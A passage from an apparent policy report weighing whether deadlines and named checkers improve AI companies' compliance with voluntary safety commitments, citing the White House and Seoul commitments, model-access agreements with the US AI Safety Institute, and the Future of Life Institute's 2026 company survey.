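There is stronger evidence that deadlines help. Companies met about half of the items in the White House commitments, which had no deadlines. The Seoul commitments had one, and most of the signatories that ever published a framework had done so within a few weeks of it. The number of published frameworks then stopped rising, which suggests that a deadline has little effect after it passes if nobody follows up with the companies that missed it. But publishing a document is easier than most of what the White House asked for, so the deadline may explain only part of the difference.

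There is least evidence on whether naming a checker helps, because neither list named one. The closest example is the 2023 commitment to share information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, both by signing agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Britain's institute also obtained models by repeatedly asking for them. In both countries, a particular office was waiting for the company to act. But OpenAI and Anthropic may have signed the American agreements because they were already the most willing to cooperate.

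Nonprofits do most of the checking at present, and they depend on companies to answer their questions. Five of the nine companies took part in the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. xAI did not, though it had answered in the previous editions. It dropped from fourth place to seventh and received an F. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies.
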